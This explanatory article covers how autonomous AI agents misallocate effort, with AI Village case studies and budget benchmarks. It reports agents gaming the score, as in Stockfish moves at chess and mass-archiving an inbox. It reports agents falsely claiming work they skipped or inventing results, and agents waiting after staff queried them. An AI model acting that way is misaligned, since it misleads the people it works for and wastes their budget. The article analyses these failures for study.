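# Prioritisation failures in autonomous AI agents: how to recognise, measure and correct them

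## What prioritisation means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. When it has a broad goal and limited time or money, it must prioritise, which means deciding what to work on, in what order, and when to stop. This is a different skill from doing the work itself. An agent can write good letters, repair a web page and keep tidy notes, yet achieve very little because it spent most of its time on the notes.

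### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (a web browser, a command line, a file system), a memory, instructions, and the signal to take its next step. The usual arrangement is a loop, which *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes as plan, act, observe. The model writes a plan, then a piece of code. The scaffold runs the code and adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and the model plans again. The model's only record of its past is that growing text and any notes it saved to a file. If an agent doesn't record that it has finished a task, it may well repeat it, as the agent in the paper sometimes did.

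In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running inside a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to answer, during which the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes to check for a reply. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for building and submitting the app. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of test an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, real-world task that an agent attempts once or a few times and that people judge mainly by reading the agent's logs closely.

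A budget is whatever limits a run: hours, money, number of actions, or tokens (the fragments of words that model providers charge for). Often several limits apply at once. In the two research projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), each agent had to balance its own tokens, outside computing power and time. Both runs used less than half of their money for model calls, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Stopping early is also a way of allocating a budget, and it was the right choice only if the agent had nothing better to do with those seven hours.

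An open-ended goal does not list the tasks and has no single finished state. The AI Village, a project that gives agents from several companies a computer each and a shared group chat, uses such goals. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, its staff set 16 of them for 19 models between April and December 2025, and the agents spent between 20 and 80 hours on each. One was "Raise money for charity", which has no target amount and does not specify whether to write to donors, build a website or organise an event.

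An agent that carries out instructions well may still be poor at choosing what to do. Nachkov and colleagues let Qwen3-4B, a small model that reliably followed long and detailed instructions, set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect squares, and it solved these tasks very well. The researchers suspect that the model had never been trained to generate tasks and fell back on exercises common in its training data. The example shows that this can happen, but a model this small, from 2025, is poor evidence about current agents.

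In everyday use, people still do most of the planning for AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It found that, on average, the person made about 70% of the planning decisions (choosing the task, the general approach and when the work is finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to edit and which commands to use). These percentages are rough because a model attributed the decisions by reading transcripts. The study also excluded non-interactive use, where agents probably make more of the planning decisions. An agent could therefore succeed in millions of coding sessions and still prioritise poorly when it has to plan alone.

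### Marginal value and regret

The marginal value of an activity is how much one more unit of budget spent on it contributes to the goal. An agent prioritises well when it spends each unit of budget on the activity with the highest marginal value.

In an invented example, an agent has four hours to raise money for a charity and three tasks it could work on. The table shows how many dollars each successive hour on each task raises. Further hours on the page or the plan add nothing.

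| Hour on this activity | Writing to likely donors | Repairing the payment page | Polishing a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Second | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The four most valuable hours are worth 100, 80, 60 and 30, so the best allocation is three hours on letters and one on repairs, for a total of 270. Suppose the agent instead spends two hours polishing the plan, one writing letters and one repairing the page. It gets 10 + 5 + 100 + 80 = 195.

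Regret is the name for the shortfall. Write $V(a)$ for the value that an allocation $a$ produces, and $a^{*}$ for the best allocation that the same budget allows. Then

$$R(a) = V(a^{*}) - V(a)$$

and the agent's regret is 270 − 195 = 75. Put as a ratio, it reached 195/270, or 72%, of the best possible result. Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, a test of how agents spend a limited allowance of reusable tools, score models with the same kind of ratio: the value that the agent obtained divided by the most that anyone could have obtained.

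The entire 75-dollar shortfall came from the two hours of polishing, which earned 15 dollars when two more hours of letters would have earned 90. The agent did nothing badly, and the polishing did improve the plan. With seven hours instead of four, the best allocation would include an hour of polishing, so whether that hour is a mistake depends on how much time the agent has.

Picking the best remaining hour each time works here because each further hour on an activity is worth less than the last and no activity affects another. *ZEBRA* (2026), a method for splitting a fixed sum of money among the phases of a job that several agents share, handles the continuous version. It treats the split as a knapsack problem (how to pack the most value into limited space) and searches for a single cut-off rate. Each phase receives money until the next dollar there would earn no more than the cut-off,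 and the method raises or lowers the cut-off until total spending matches the budget. In the invented example, the cut-off lies between 20 and 30, so only hours worth 30 or more are chosen.

### Why real goals are harder

Real agents aren't given the table. *ZEBRA* has a language model estimate the value curves, and an agent working alone has to do something similar, usually without writing it down. It may also have to work out what the rows and columns are. *Work Agents* (2026) uses the term "work openness" for the range between a request that names the relevant files, rules and people and one that leaves the agent to discover them as it goes. The size of the job may be unknown too. *Forage V2* (2026) reports that an agent collecting documents claimed 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of them, because it assumed that what it had found was all there was. An agent that believes this will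 stop, which is reasonable given the belief.

Finding out the values also uses up budget. In AllocBench, an agent meets 60 problems from eight families, one after another, and may build at most three tools. Each tool handles every later problem in its family. Three of the families supply about 85% of the problems, but the agent does not know in advance which ones. The best policy is to build nothing the first time a family appears and build a tool when it appears again. Waiting loses a point for each family that turns out to be useful, but building at first sight risks using one of the three tools on a family that rarely recurs. An observer who saw only the first few turns might think that an agent following this policy was missing opportunities.

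This makes "the best possible allocation" slightly ambiguous. Wang and Xu compare each agent with the best result it could have achieved if it had known the whole sequence from the start. Even the best policy that an agent could actually follow falls at least three points short of that, out of roughly fifty, so part of any regret measured this way comes from ignorance that the agent could not have avoided. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that real decision-makers look for solutions that are good enough given their limits, and suggests judging an agent's decision by the information, time and resources that it had when it decided. The patient agent has no regret by that standard. Both standards are useful, but they give different numbers, so anyone who reports a regret figure ought to say which one they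 used. Deliberation also uses up the budget, so an agent that spends three of its four hours working out the ideal use of the last one has not prioritised well either.

Tasks also depend on one another. If the charity's payment page rejects every card, letters bring in nothing until the agent repairs the page. The 100 dollars in the table then come from repairing the page and then sending the letters, not from the letters alone.

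The simple rule of always taking the most valuable next hour fails when work produces value only later. If, in the example, the first hour of repairs achieved nothing and the second completed the job and brought in 100, an agent following the rule would never start on the page. It would collect 200, mostly from letters, while two hours of letters and two of repairs would have given it 260. Planning often works this way, and so does building tools, which Wang and Xu describe as an investment in which a fixed effort now makes future work easier. So nobody can tell whether an activity was a waste just from the kind of activity it was. An hour on a plan may be the best hour of the run if the plan changes what the agent does afterwards.

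An activity counts as low-value only in comparison with something else the agent could have done with the same budget. In the iPhone app case, the agent spent $25 on the app itself and $975 on checking for an email. It had already submitted the app and had to wait for Apple, so the realistic alternative was to check less often or more cheaply. The agent had little control over the frequency, because OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default and the experimenters had shortened the interval to five. It had at least some control over the cost of each check. Midway through the wait, it handed the checks to subordinate agents and switched to shorter memory files without being prompted, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. The agent can fairly be criticised for not doing this sooner, but that is a much milder criticism than saying it should have spent the $975 on something else.

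### Four failures that look similar

An agent may achieve little for reasons other than poor priorities, such as being unable to do the work. In an AI Village contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking, and it blamed the system for the results. Listing a product was the right first task for a shop, so the value the agent lost was execution loss rather than selection loss, which comes from picking the wrong work. An evaluator can separate the two by giving the agent well-chosen tasks and seeing how much loss remains. After several days of failed clicks, though, carrying on is itself a choice, and if the agent could have asked for help or sold the goods some other way, it was also setting priorities badly.

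Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that most newer models resist it under direct pressure but can pick it up from the record of a weaker agent's work. A drifting agent may divide its budget well but for the wrong goal, whereas an agent with poor priorities serves the right goal inefficiently. The two can be hard to tell apart from the agent's activity alone. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. This was poor prioritisation if the spreadsheets served the assigned goal weakly, for example by tracking potential donors, but goal drift if they had no connection with the charity.

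An agent can also game the score. In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, pick their moves. Gemini 3 Pro, whose goal was to get an inbox down to zero, archived every email at once. Judged by the score, this is excellent prioritisation because it earns most of the points for almost none of the effort. The loss is visible only when the result is judged by what the person who set the goal wanted. An evaluator who computes regret from a score that agents can game will therefore rank the agent that games it best at the top.

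The remaining case is an agent that claims to have done work it skipped. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a July article in Fortune, relates an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to check each of 80 files, report any problems and fix those it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and concerns a single user, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the difference between poor prioritisation and false reporting. The user had already decided that every file should be checked. If the agent had chosen the 11 most important files and said so, one could argue about its priorities (and its obedience). Instead, it reported falsely. It also lacked the excuse available to the document-collecting agent in *Forage V2*, because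 it could see that there were 80 files.

False reports still make priorities harder to study, because a summary that lists skipped work as finished hides which tasks the agent worked on. Tekofsky describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them. An agent's action log is therefore better evidence of its priorities than its own summary.

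### What a pass mark leaves untested

Most of what people know about agents' abilities comes from benchmarks, which are large sets of automatically graded tasks. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a real software project and a description of a problem in it, then runs hidden tests on the agent's repair. Before the agent starts, the benchmark's designers have done most of the prioritising by picking the task, making sure it is worth doing and defining when it is finished.

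The agent from the invented example would pass such a benchmark, because it does each task well. One test would check the letters it writes to donors, and another would check that payments go through after it repairs the payment page. Neither would measure the two hours it spent polishing, which cost it more than a quarter of what it could have raised.

An agent working on a defined task still has some choices to make. When fixing a bug, it has to decide which file to read first and when to abandon an approach that isn't working, and bad decisions will hurt its results if the time limit is tight. So a benchmark does test a little prioritisation among steps towards a goal that somebody else has chosen, but it doesn't test whether the agent can judge if that goal is worth the time.

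Benchmark designers could not easily correct this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely, grade automatically, and run cheaply and quickly. Precise specifications remove the ambiguity that would force an agent to choose, and small budgets leave it no room to waste resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap": systems often perform impressively in controlled settings and worse in real-world conditions. Untested priorities could account for part of that gap, but so could two factors the report mentions, the narrowness of the tests and the leaking of test questions into training data. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

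A benchmark can measure some of the missing skill by dropping the pass mark. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and scores them continuously, with no threshold at which the work is done. It argues that hidden pass/fail tests like those of SWE-bench show whether the agent succeeded, but not whether it could have foreseen the result. Agents had to judge when to stop, and 91% of attempts ended with the agent's own final submission. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time available, Claude Fable 5.1 used 65%, and a model called Inkling used 8%.

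Those percentages do not rank the models by judgement, because OWE-Bench gives no credit for unused time and does not include cost in the score. An agent therefore has little reason to stop while it might still improve its result. Cost might matter to someone paying for the attempts, though. An average attempt by Astra cost $235 and scored 44%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 55% for $105. An agent in OWE-Bench also decides only what to test, which version to submit and when to stop. The benchmark sets the objective, so the agent does not decide whether the aircraft is worth designing.

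To see how an agent prioritises, someone has to give it a goal and leave it to find the tasks. *My pitch for the AI Village* calls the Village "kinda an anti-benchmark" because it shows how agents do when nobody breaks the problem down for them. This setup is harder to control, since the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, among other agents that can mislead it. For example, o3 once convinced the rest that a 93-person contact list existed, and every agent lost more than eight hours as a result. Tekofsky therefore treats events in the Village as existence proofs, which show that an agent can misspend its time in a certain way but not how often it would do so again.

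## What misplaced effort looks like in long runs

Agents in the AI Village, which has run every weekday since April 2025, have misspent time in many ways. AI Digest, the research initiative behind the project, publishes the agents' chat messages, actions and memory files, so outsiders can compare what an agent did with what it claimed.

### How the Village works

Each agent has its own computer, a Google account, and access to the internet and the shared group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. By the second half of 2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account by Kozobarich.

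According to AI Village's FAQ, before each action, such as a click or a message, an agent reads its instructions, its memory file, the latest chat messages and its recent actions. After 40 actions, the scaffold prompts it to choose what to save to its memory file, then starts a new session with the updated file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. The file carries over from one goal to the next, so it can still contain a to-do list for an earlier goal.

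Village staff open each goal with a message and usually send one to four more a week. They sometimes let an agent stray on purpose to see how far it will go. A detour in the Village can therefore last longer than it would if an employer were paying for results.

Much of the detail about individual goals comes from the Village's online timeline. Claude models write the timeline's summaries, and each summary carries a notice that it might contain inaccuracies.

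### Paperwork in place of the task

In July 2025 the staff asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, three agents separately wrote nearly identical frameworks, and the group then added task descriptions, scoring rules and categories. After ten days, a staff member pointed out that they had spent almost all their time editing documents and asked them to act. Claude Opus 4 then began building small web applications, about one every 25 minutes. It exaggerated how many tests it had completed, but the applications suggest that it could have started much earlier, so for this agent the ten days were mostly selection loss. Other agents struggled with basic tools once they tried the tests, so better priorities would have helped them less.

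The assignment required some of the writing, since a benchmark needs task descriptions. But a third version of the framework added little to the first, and the agents left half of the goal untouched while they refined their scoring rules.

The next month's goal was to complete as many computer games as possible in five days of three hours each. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, a staff account of the week, Binksmith reports that GPT-5 spent a day and a half writing a scoresheet and trying to share it. The sheet had sensible headings but little useful data. OpenAI's o3 spent nearly the whole week on spreadsheets. After staff reminded it of the goal on the first day, it played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would continue, and went straight back to the spreadsheets.

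The scoresheet is easy to spot in a log, but GPT-5's choice of game may have been a bigger mistake. It chose Minesweeper within a minute of starting and never switched, although its moves were probably about as good as random ones. Another day and a half of Minesweeper would probably have won nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and found one that suits a slow agent, Progress Knight, in which players advance mainly by waiting. Binksmith attributes this to luck, because Gemini had dropped most of the other games after mistaking its own errors for bugs. Tekofsky adds that when staff repeated the exercise without letting agents share information, the agents again stayed with the first game they tried. Playing a game looks like work on the goal, so an evaluator who searches only for paperwork would miss a poor choice of game.

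A newer model misplaced its effort in a subtler way. From July to November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the goal of maximising its balance of mana, the play money on the prediction market Manifold. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how the model wrote itself controls, including probabilities that it fixed before looking at a trade, caps on related bets and a public ledger. For weeks it reported checks and rejected trades, but traded almost nothing. When a staff member asked about this, Sol conceded that the process was too elaborate to maximise mana. It changed course only after an outside collaborator criticised it. It then placed about sixteen trades that day and finished with a trading profit of roughly 1,515 mana.

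Controls are harder to dismiss as misplaced effort than an empty scoresheet, because caution can prevent losses. Sol's later profit suggests that Sol had been passing up worthwhile trades in the earlier weeks, though nobody knows how many the market offered then.

Paperwork can also grow through steps that each look reasonable. Kozobarich describes agents brainstorming a scavenger hunt for humans. The hunt needed locations, the locations needed data, and the data seemed to need a dashboard. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The agents pursued a reduced version, a collection of photographs and environmental data. According to AI Digest's timeline, they lost two full days because they could not share a working link to the submission form.

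The same thing has happened outside the Village. Kozobarich reports an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents were supposed to write a constitution and then use it to make policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

An evaluator can check whether a document was worth writing by searching the log for later uses of it. Kozobarich found that Village agents often write documents that go unused. They write guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers about them, and record lessons that they later have to learn again.

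### One obstacle that takes over the run

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two weeks of misclicks in the merchandise contest are the Village's best-known example of an agent stuck on one obstacle. Tekofsky suggests that Gemini's memory made the problem worse. Gemini recorded its failed clicks as system errors, which led it to attribute the next failure to the system too. A copy of the model without that memory might have behaved differently.

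During the benchmark goal, o3 tried to restore one deleted row in a spreadsheet, a job that AI Digest estimates in its summary should have taken 30 seconds. The agent began on Day 120 of the Village and was still scrolling through the file's version history on Day 133, when the goal ended. Its notes recorded some progress, such as reaching an earlier date in the list of saved versions. But for days, every update described progress on the obstacle without mentioning what the restored row would do for the goal, which is a useful sign of misplaced effort.

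A long struggle can be justified, however. In November 2025 the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game. Eleven days in, according to AI Digest's timeline, they had spent most of their time on deployment bugs and login problems, although they had also sent more than 120 marketing emails. The game couldn't become popular until people could open it, so fixing the deployment was worth more than any other task until it worked. To judge whether the agents spent too long on it, the reader would need to know how long the game was unavailable and whether they could have published it more simply.

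How the agents spent the last day of the October 2025 poverty goal is harder to defend. They had built a website that helps people find benefits they qualify for, and had emailed more than 50 charities without a reply. They then spent the entire day on a two-space indentation error in a configuration file, but login failures prevented them from uploading the file. Even if they had fixed the problem that afternoon, there would have been almost no time for anyone to use the site.

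To judge such cases, an evaluator needs to estimate what success would have made possible, how likely it was, and what other routes were available. Hours spent are a poor substitute for these estimates. o3's row would have enabled almost nothing at any point in the run.

Some older models still got stuck in 2026. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, a post from July, reports that after more than 1,427 hours Gemini 2.5 Pro was keeping a log of "irrefutable proof" that a hostile intelligence was working against it through the system. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) records that in October DeepSeek-V3.2 spent nearly seven hours seeking an email confirmation from a help desk that never replied, and then declared its goal fully achieved.

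### Work on a false premise

In 2025, every agent spent more than eight hours searching for a contact list of 93 people that o3 had invented. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's timeline gives 48 hours for the whole goal, so the search took at least a sixth of the time. Emailing 93 interested people would have been an excellent way to fill an event, so the agents' choice was sensible if the list existed, but they made plans around it without first checking that it did.

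During the games week, o3 also spent five days looking for a spreadsheet it called the "environment matrix", which Binksmith thinks probably never existed. o3's memory file was full of tasks about the spreadsheet from an earlier holiday period, and o3 left them in place when it added the new goal.

A false belief can also waste time by leading agents to rule out a better option. For weeks in early 2026, agents believed that only administrators could publish websites from the Village's code repositories. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then found a staff comment explaining that a repository's creator could do it. The agents published a handbook within minutes. This failure would be hard to see in a log, because the agents were busy with other work in the meantime.

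Agents can also misplace effort because of false results. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was working on a GitHub campaign partly because of results that did not exist. It reported posting seven comments to project maintainers and gave itself a score of 98.2. Another agent discovered that the comments had never appeared. A broken tool had failed silently, and DeepSeek had invented its figures. DeepSeek then lowered its score to about 30 and moved to a different project.

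In each case, a check would have taken little time compared with the work that depended on it. Opening a contact list takes a minute and can save eight hours, so it's probably the best use of that minute. An evaluator who judges an agent by what it believed when it made a decision should therefore also ask what it could easily have found out.

### Watching and waiting

In spring 2026 the Village's agents held a charity fundraiser. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, and compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks. The agent in the App Store run could do nothing more until Apple made its decision, but a fundraiser offers plenty to do between donations, so each extra search took time that GPT-5.4 could have used.

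Later that year, two OpenAI models took waiting much further. GPT-5.6 Terra's goal was to maximise views on its YouTube channel. It posted a short video on its first day and, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*, had only three after about four months. Its stated reason was that uploading more without mature viewing data would be "performative". Waiting for information can be right, as it is in AllocBench, but a channel with so few videos generates very little of the data Terra was waiting for.

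GPT-5.6 Luna's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* records that Luna posted one message to each of six outside projects, received no replies and never followed up. It then waited weeks for an explicit invitation. Luna described this as respect for consent, and the Village does have reason to discourage careless outreach, because in 2025 Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. But the rules don't fully explain Luna's restraint, since by June 2026 agents needed staff approval to approach people but not to contact AIs outside the Village.

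These cases resemble idle drift, in which an agent repeatedly chooses to do nothing while writing sensible assessments and plans. Both agents received automatic reminders that they were idling, and replied with long, courteous explanations of why waiting was correct. When a staff member asked directly, each agent conceded that it could do more, then kept waiting.

Counting actions would not have revealed the problem. According to AI Digest's figures, Terra took 96,768 computer actions in 690 hours, or 140 an hour, while Sol, which traded heavily in its later months, took 78 an hour. Automatic detection can also mistake legitimate work for idling. By August 2026 agents were complaining that the automatic reminders could not distinguish legitimate monitoring from idling, and the staff switched the reminders off after more than 40 apparent misfires.

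### Output without an audience

During the 2026 fundraiser, Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents. Tekofsky reports that the platform had 37 writers and that Opus had written 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Other AI agents are unlikely donors, and there is no evidence that the comments raised any money.

Posting the comments took less effort than their number suggests. At Terra's rate of 140 actions an hour, posting them one at a time would have taken more than 1,300 hours, so Opus almost certainly used a script. The fundraiser lost the time Opus spent writing and supervising the script, which may have been short. Opus also created the donation page and a promotional video.

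Village agents have since produced other things in large quantities. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in one day about how groups of agents coordinate, and observed that nobody had read all of the first 51. AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,000 short essays, totalling about 300,000 words, during the working day on 3 July.

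Whether the essays were a failure of prioritisation depends partly on the instructions. Both agents were free to choose their own projects, as others had been during a week in December in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), so they neglected no assigned goal. In February the staff had also urged the agents not to "sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions. An agent that follows this advice and has no particular audience in mind may well write 52 essays. Instructions against idleness probably lead agents to waste less effort on waiting and more on overproduction.

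High volume can be valuable when somebody uses or checks the output. Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures between July and November 2026, by AI Digest's count. Each disproof gave a definite answer that others could test. Other agents reran its programs, read its code and found errors, and it retracted fifteen claims. By the end of that period, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built an animal welfare site with 122,729 pages. The page count doesn't show whether the site helped any animals, which depends on who read it and what they did afterwards.

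### Conversation until the credit ran out

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* recounts a meeting in which he asked them about their weekend. One claimed to have been hiking, and others joined in with hiking stories. Ratliff logged off, but the agents kept planning a company trip to the wilderness until they had used up his $30 of prepaid credit.

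Ratliff had started the topic, and his software evidently had no rule that ended a conversation when he left, so the setup caused part of the waste. His next arrangement is better evidence of the agents' priorities. He and a technical adviser gave each agent a limited number of turns, and the agents often used them to compliment one another. The limit reduced how much a meeting could waste, but the agents still used their turns poorly.

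Misplaced effort can also look productive, as it did in the Village in summer 2026, when DeepSeek-V3.2 led a campaign to add automatic tests to the Village's software projects. AI Digest's summary of the campaign describes a very large volume of self-congratulatory documentation and chat. The campaign reached half of the projects with the help of a script that made the changes in bulk. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did most of the technical work, including merging changes and fixing bugs, while DeepSeek wrote about it. Judging contributions by the number of messages would have given DeepSeek too much of the credit.

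### What changed between generations

Tekofsky's review finds a clear improvement during 2025. Models from the spring invented contact lists, abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets or gave up, while models from the winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks. GPT-5.2, for example, had not shown o3's habits of abandoning its goal and inventing resources. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the Village's chess tournament, compared with 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, compared with Sonnet's 8. These counts show faster and more reliable execution, but not whether the newer model chose its work better.

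Tekofsky also notes that effectiveness often drops once the most obvious tasks are done. In November 2025, for example, the agents' goal was to start a blog on Substack and join the "blogosphere". *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's account, lists ten agents that had set up blogs but reports that they pursued the second half of the goal less consistently. Starting a blog is a known procedure with a visible end, but nobody had listed the tasks involved in joining a community of writers, such as deciding whom to read, what to answer and whether anybody wants to hear from the agent.

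The long run of 2026 is an example of misplaced effort. On 6 July, staff gave 22 agents individual goals and told them to maximise those goals. The run lasted 742 hours and ended on 6 November. According to AI Digest's summary, there were early successes, including a merchandise sale within 90 minutes. By November, many agents were on standby or repeating fixed routines. On 3 November, a staff member told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its Twitter posts had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting. It agreed, and spent the rest of the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis.

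Claude Opus 5 kept finding new results until the last day, so decline is not inevitable. But a person had moved it from word puzzles to mathematics in July, and mathematics always has more well-defined problems to work on. Its success is good evidence that it can persist, but weaker evidence that it could have found such productive work on its own.

Since early 2025, the typical failure seems to have shifted from straying from the goal to repeating the same activity in pursuit of it long after that activity has stopped helping. This reading is tentative because the goals, daily hours and instructions changed along with the models, and an agent has far more time to run out of ideas in four months than in one week.

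### Two fundraisers

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to raise money for charity, and four agents raised $1,984. In spring 2026, much more capable models raised $510. These totals do not show that the newer agents set worse priorities.

Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to lower human interest. People who followed the Village were the main source of donations in 2025, when they could talk to and help the agents in the chat. In 2026 only agents could use the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty. These changes reduced the amount that any agent could have raised.

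Regret depends on the best possible total, which nobody measured in either year. Suppose, with invented figures, that it was $4,000 in 2025 and $600 in 2026. The 2025 group would have raised about half of what was possible and the 2026 group 85%, so the 2026 group would have allocated its time better despite raising less. Different figures could reverse the result. The small numbers weaken the comparison further. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign had reached $65 from two donors. One more supporter giving $500 would have nearly doubled the final 2026 total.

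How the agents spent their time is better evidence. Tekofsky reports that they aimed most of their promotion in 2026 at other AIs. Kozobarich found that agents running a Village fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders worried that people would not trust an AI with their money, and put more effort into proofs and public receipts than into reaching donors. She acknowledges that outreach was difficult because the agents had rules against contacting people cold and were reluctant to open social media accounts. Some work on receipts was probably worthwhile, but GPT-5.4 had barely ten Twitter followers, so too few people knew about the campaign for distrust to be its main problem.

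The 2025 agents misallocated effort too. AI Digest, in its timeline, criticises their tendency to write coordination documents instead of fundraising. They still raised almost four times as much money, because they had an audience willing to give.

### How far to trust the record

The Village has only one copy of each model, so a habit may come from the model, that copy's history or the other agents around it. Tekofsky mentions trials in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone and was typically about as effective as the whole group. This suggests that the additional agents contributed little, though the trials were few and she gives no measurements.

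Weak computer use also makes an agent's priorities look worse than they are. An agent that misreads its screen needs hours for a task that a person finishes in minutes, so its log makes it look obsessed with the task. This problem was worst for models from early 2025. The scaffold seems less likely to be responsible, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, because the staff ran a second copy of that model in a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence.

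The timeline's summaries need particular care. The page on the benchmark goal puts the documentation phase at two weeks, but by its own day numbers the phase lasted ten days. Summaries can also repeat an agent's false claims. The same page presents as fact Claude Opus 4's claim of more than 50 completed benchmarks, but Binksmith writes that Opus 4 often did only a small part of the work, such as writing a podcast script without recording the podcast. Claude models wrote the unflattering accounts of Sol, Terra and Luna, which are OpenAI models. The accounts quote the agents' admissions, which makes the main facts more credible, but a different writer might have chosen other episodes.

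The record also over-represents striking episodes, because people write about those. AI Village now offers researchers more than a year of full transcripts. Researchers could sample hours at random, classify what each agent was doing, and estimate how much time the agents lose to each kind of misplaced effort.

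## Tests where the best use of a budget is known

Nobody can calculate regret for the Village's fundraisers, because nobody knows how much the agents could have raised. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tasks with a known best result. They set a budget and decide how much of it each action uses, then work out the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and compare the agent's choices with it. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, and researchers can change the budget or the amount one action uses while keeping everything else the same.

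### Paying for better evidence

In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 304 tasks, most of them questions to answer, and a price list for ways of finding the answer. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one 22, a wider web search 70, a deep research agent 260 and asking a human 520. The price tiers loosely follow commercial prices, though the units aren't dollars. The questions come from existing datasets, and the researchers froze the documents behind each one, so they know what each action will find.

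The tasks belong to five families, which test four decisions. The table combines the two families that test the choice of model.

| What the agent faces | Tasks | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap search shows the answer | 72 | Answer without buying deep research |
| Only deep research reaches a necessary fact | 115 | Buy deep research |
| All the evidence is at hand | 107 | Use the small model if it can answer, otherwise the large one at eight times the price |
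| The question has a false premise | 10 | Look at the evidence, then decline to answer |

The researchers confirmed these policies by trying the alternatives. For the main family of model-choice tasks, they labelled a question as needing the large model only if the small one failed all three attempts and the large one usually succeeded. They also randomly changed each price by a factor of up to two. This never changed which of the two routes recorded for a task was cheaper, so the results don't depend on the exact prices.

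One question asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The answer, "Marvel", isn't in the local documents, but deep research finds it using 322 of the 480 units in the budget. Another question, with a budget of only 90 units, asks who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system. The answer, John Kukuzelis, is in a local document. A script that always uses deep research gets the first question right but uses 364 units on the second, about four times its budget. A script that searches only the local documents answers the second question with 82 units but gives up on the first.

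Formally, EcoAgent-Bench gives a run that costs $C$ under a budget $B$ the value

$$U = \begin{cases} R - \lambda C & \text{if the answer is correct and } C \le B \\ -\lambda C & \text{if the answer is wrong and } C \le B \\ -\infty & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer and $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of spending counts against it. The main results use a simpler pass mark. An agent passes if its answer is correct, it looked at evidence where the task requires this, and it stayed within the budget. Money left over earns nothing, so this pass mark catches overspending only when it breaks the budget.

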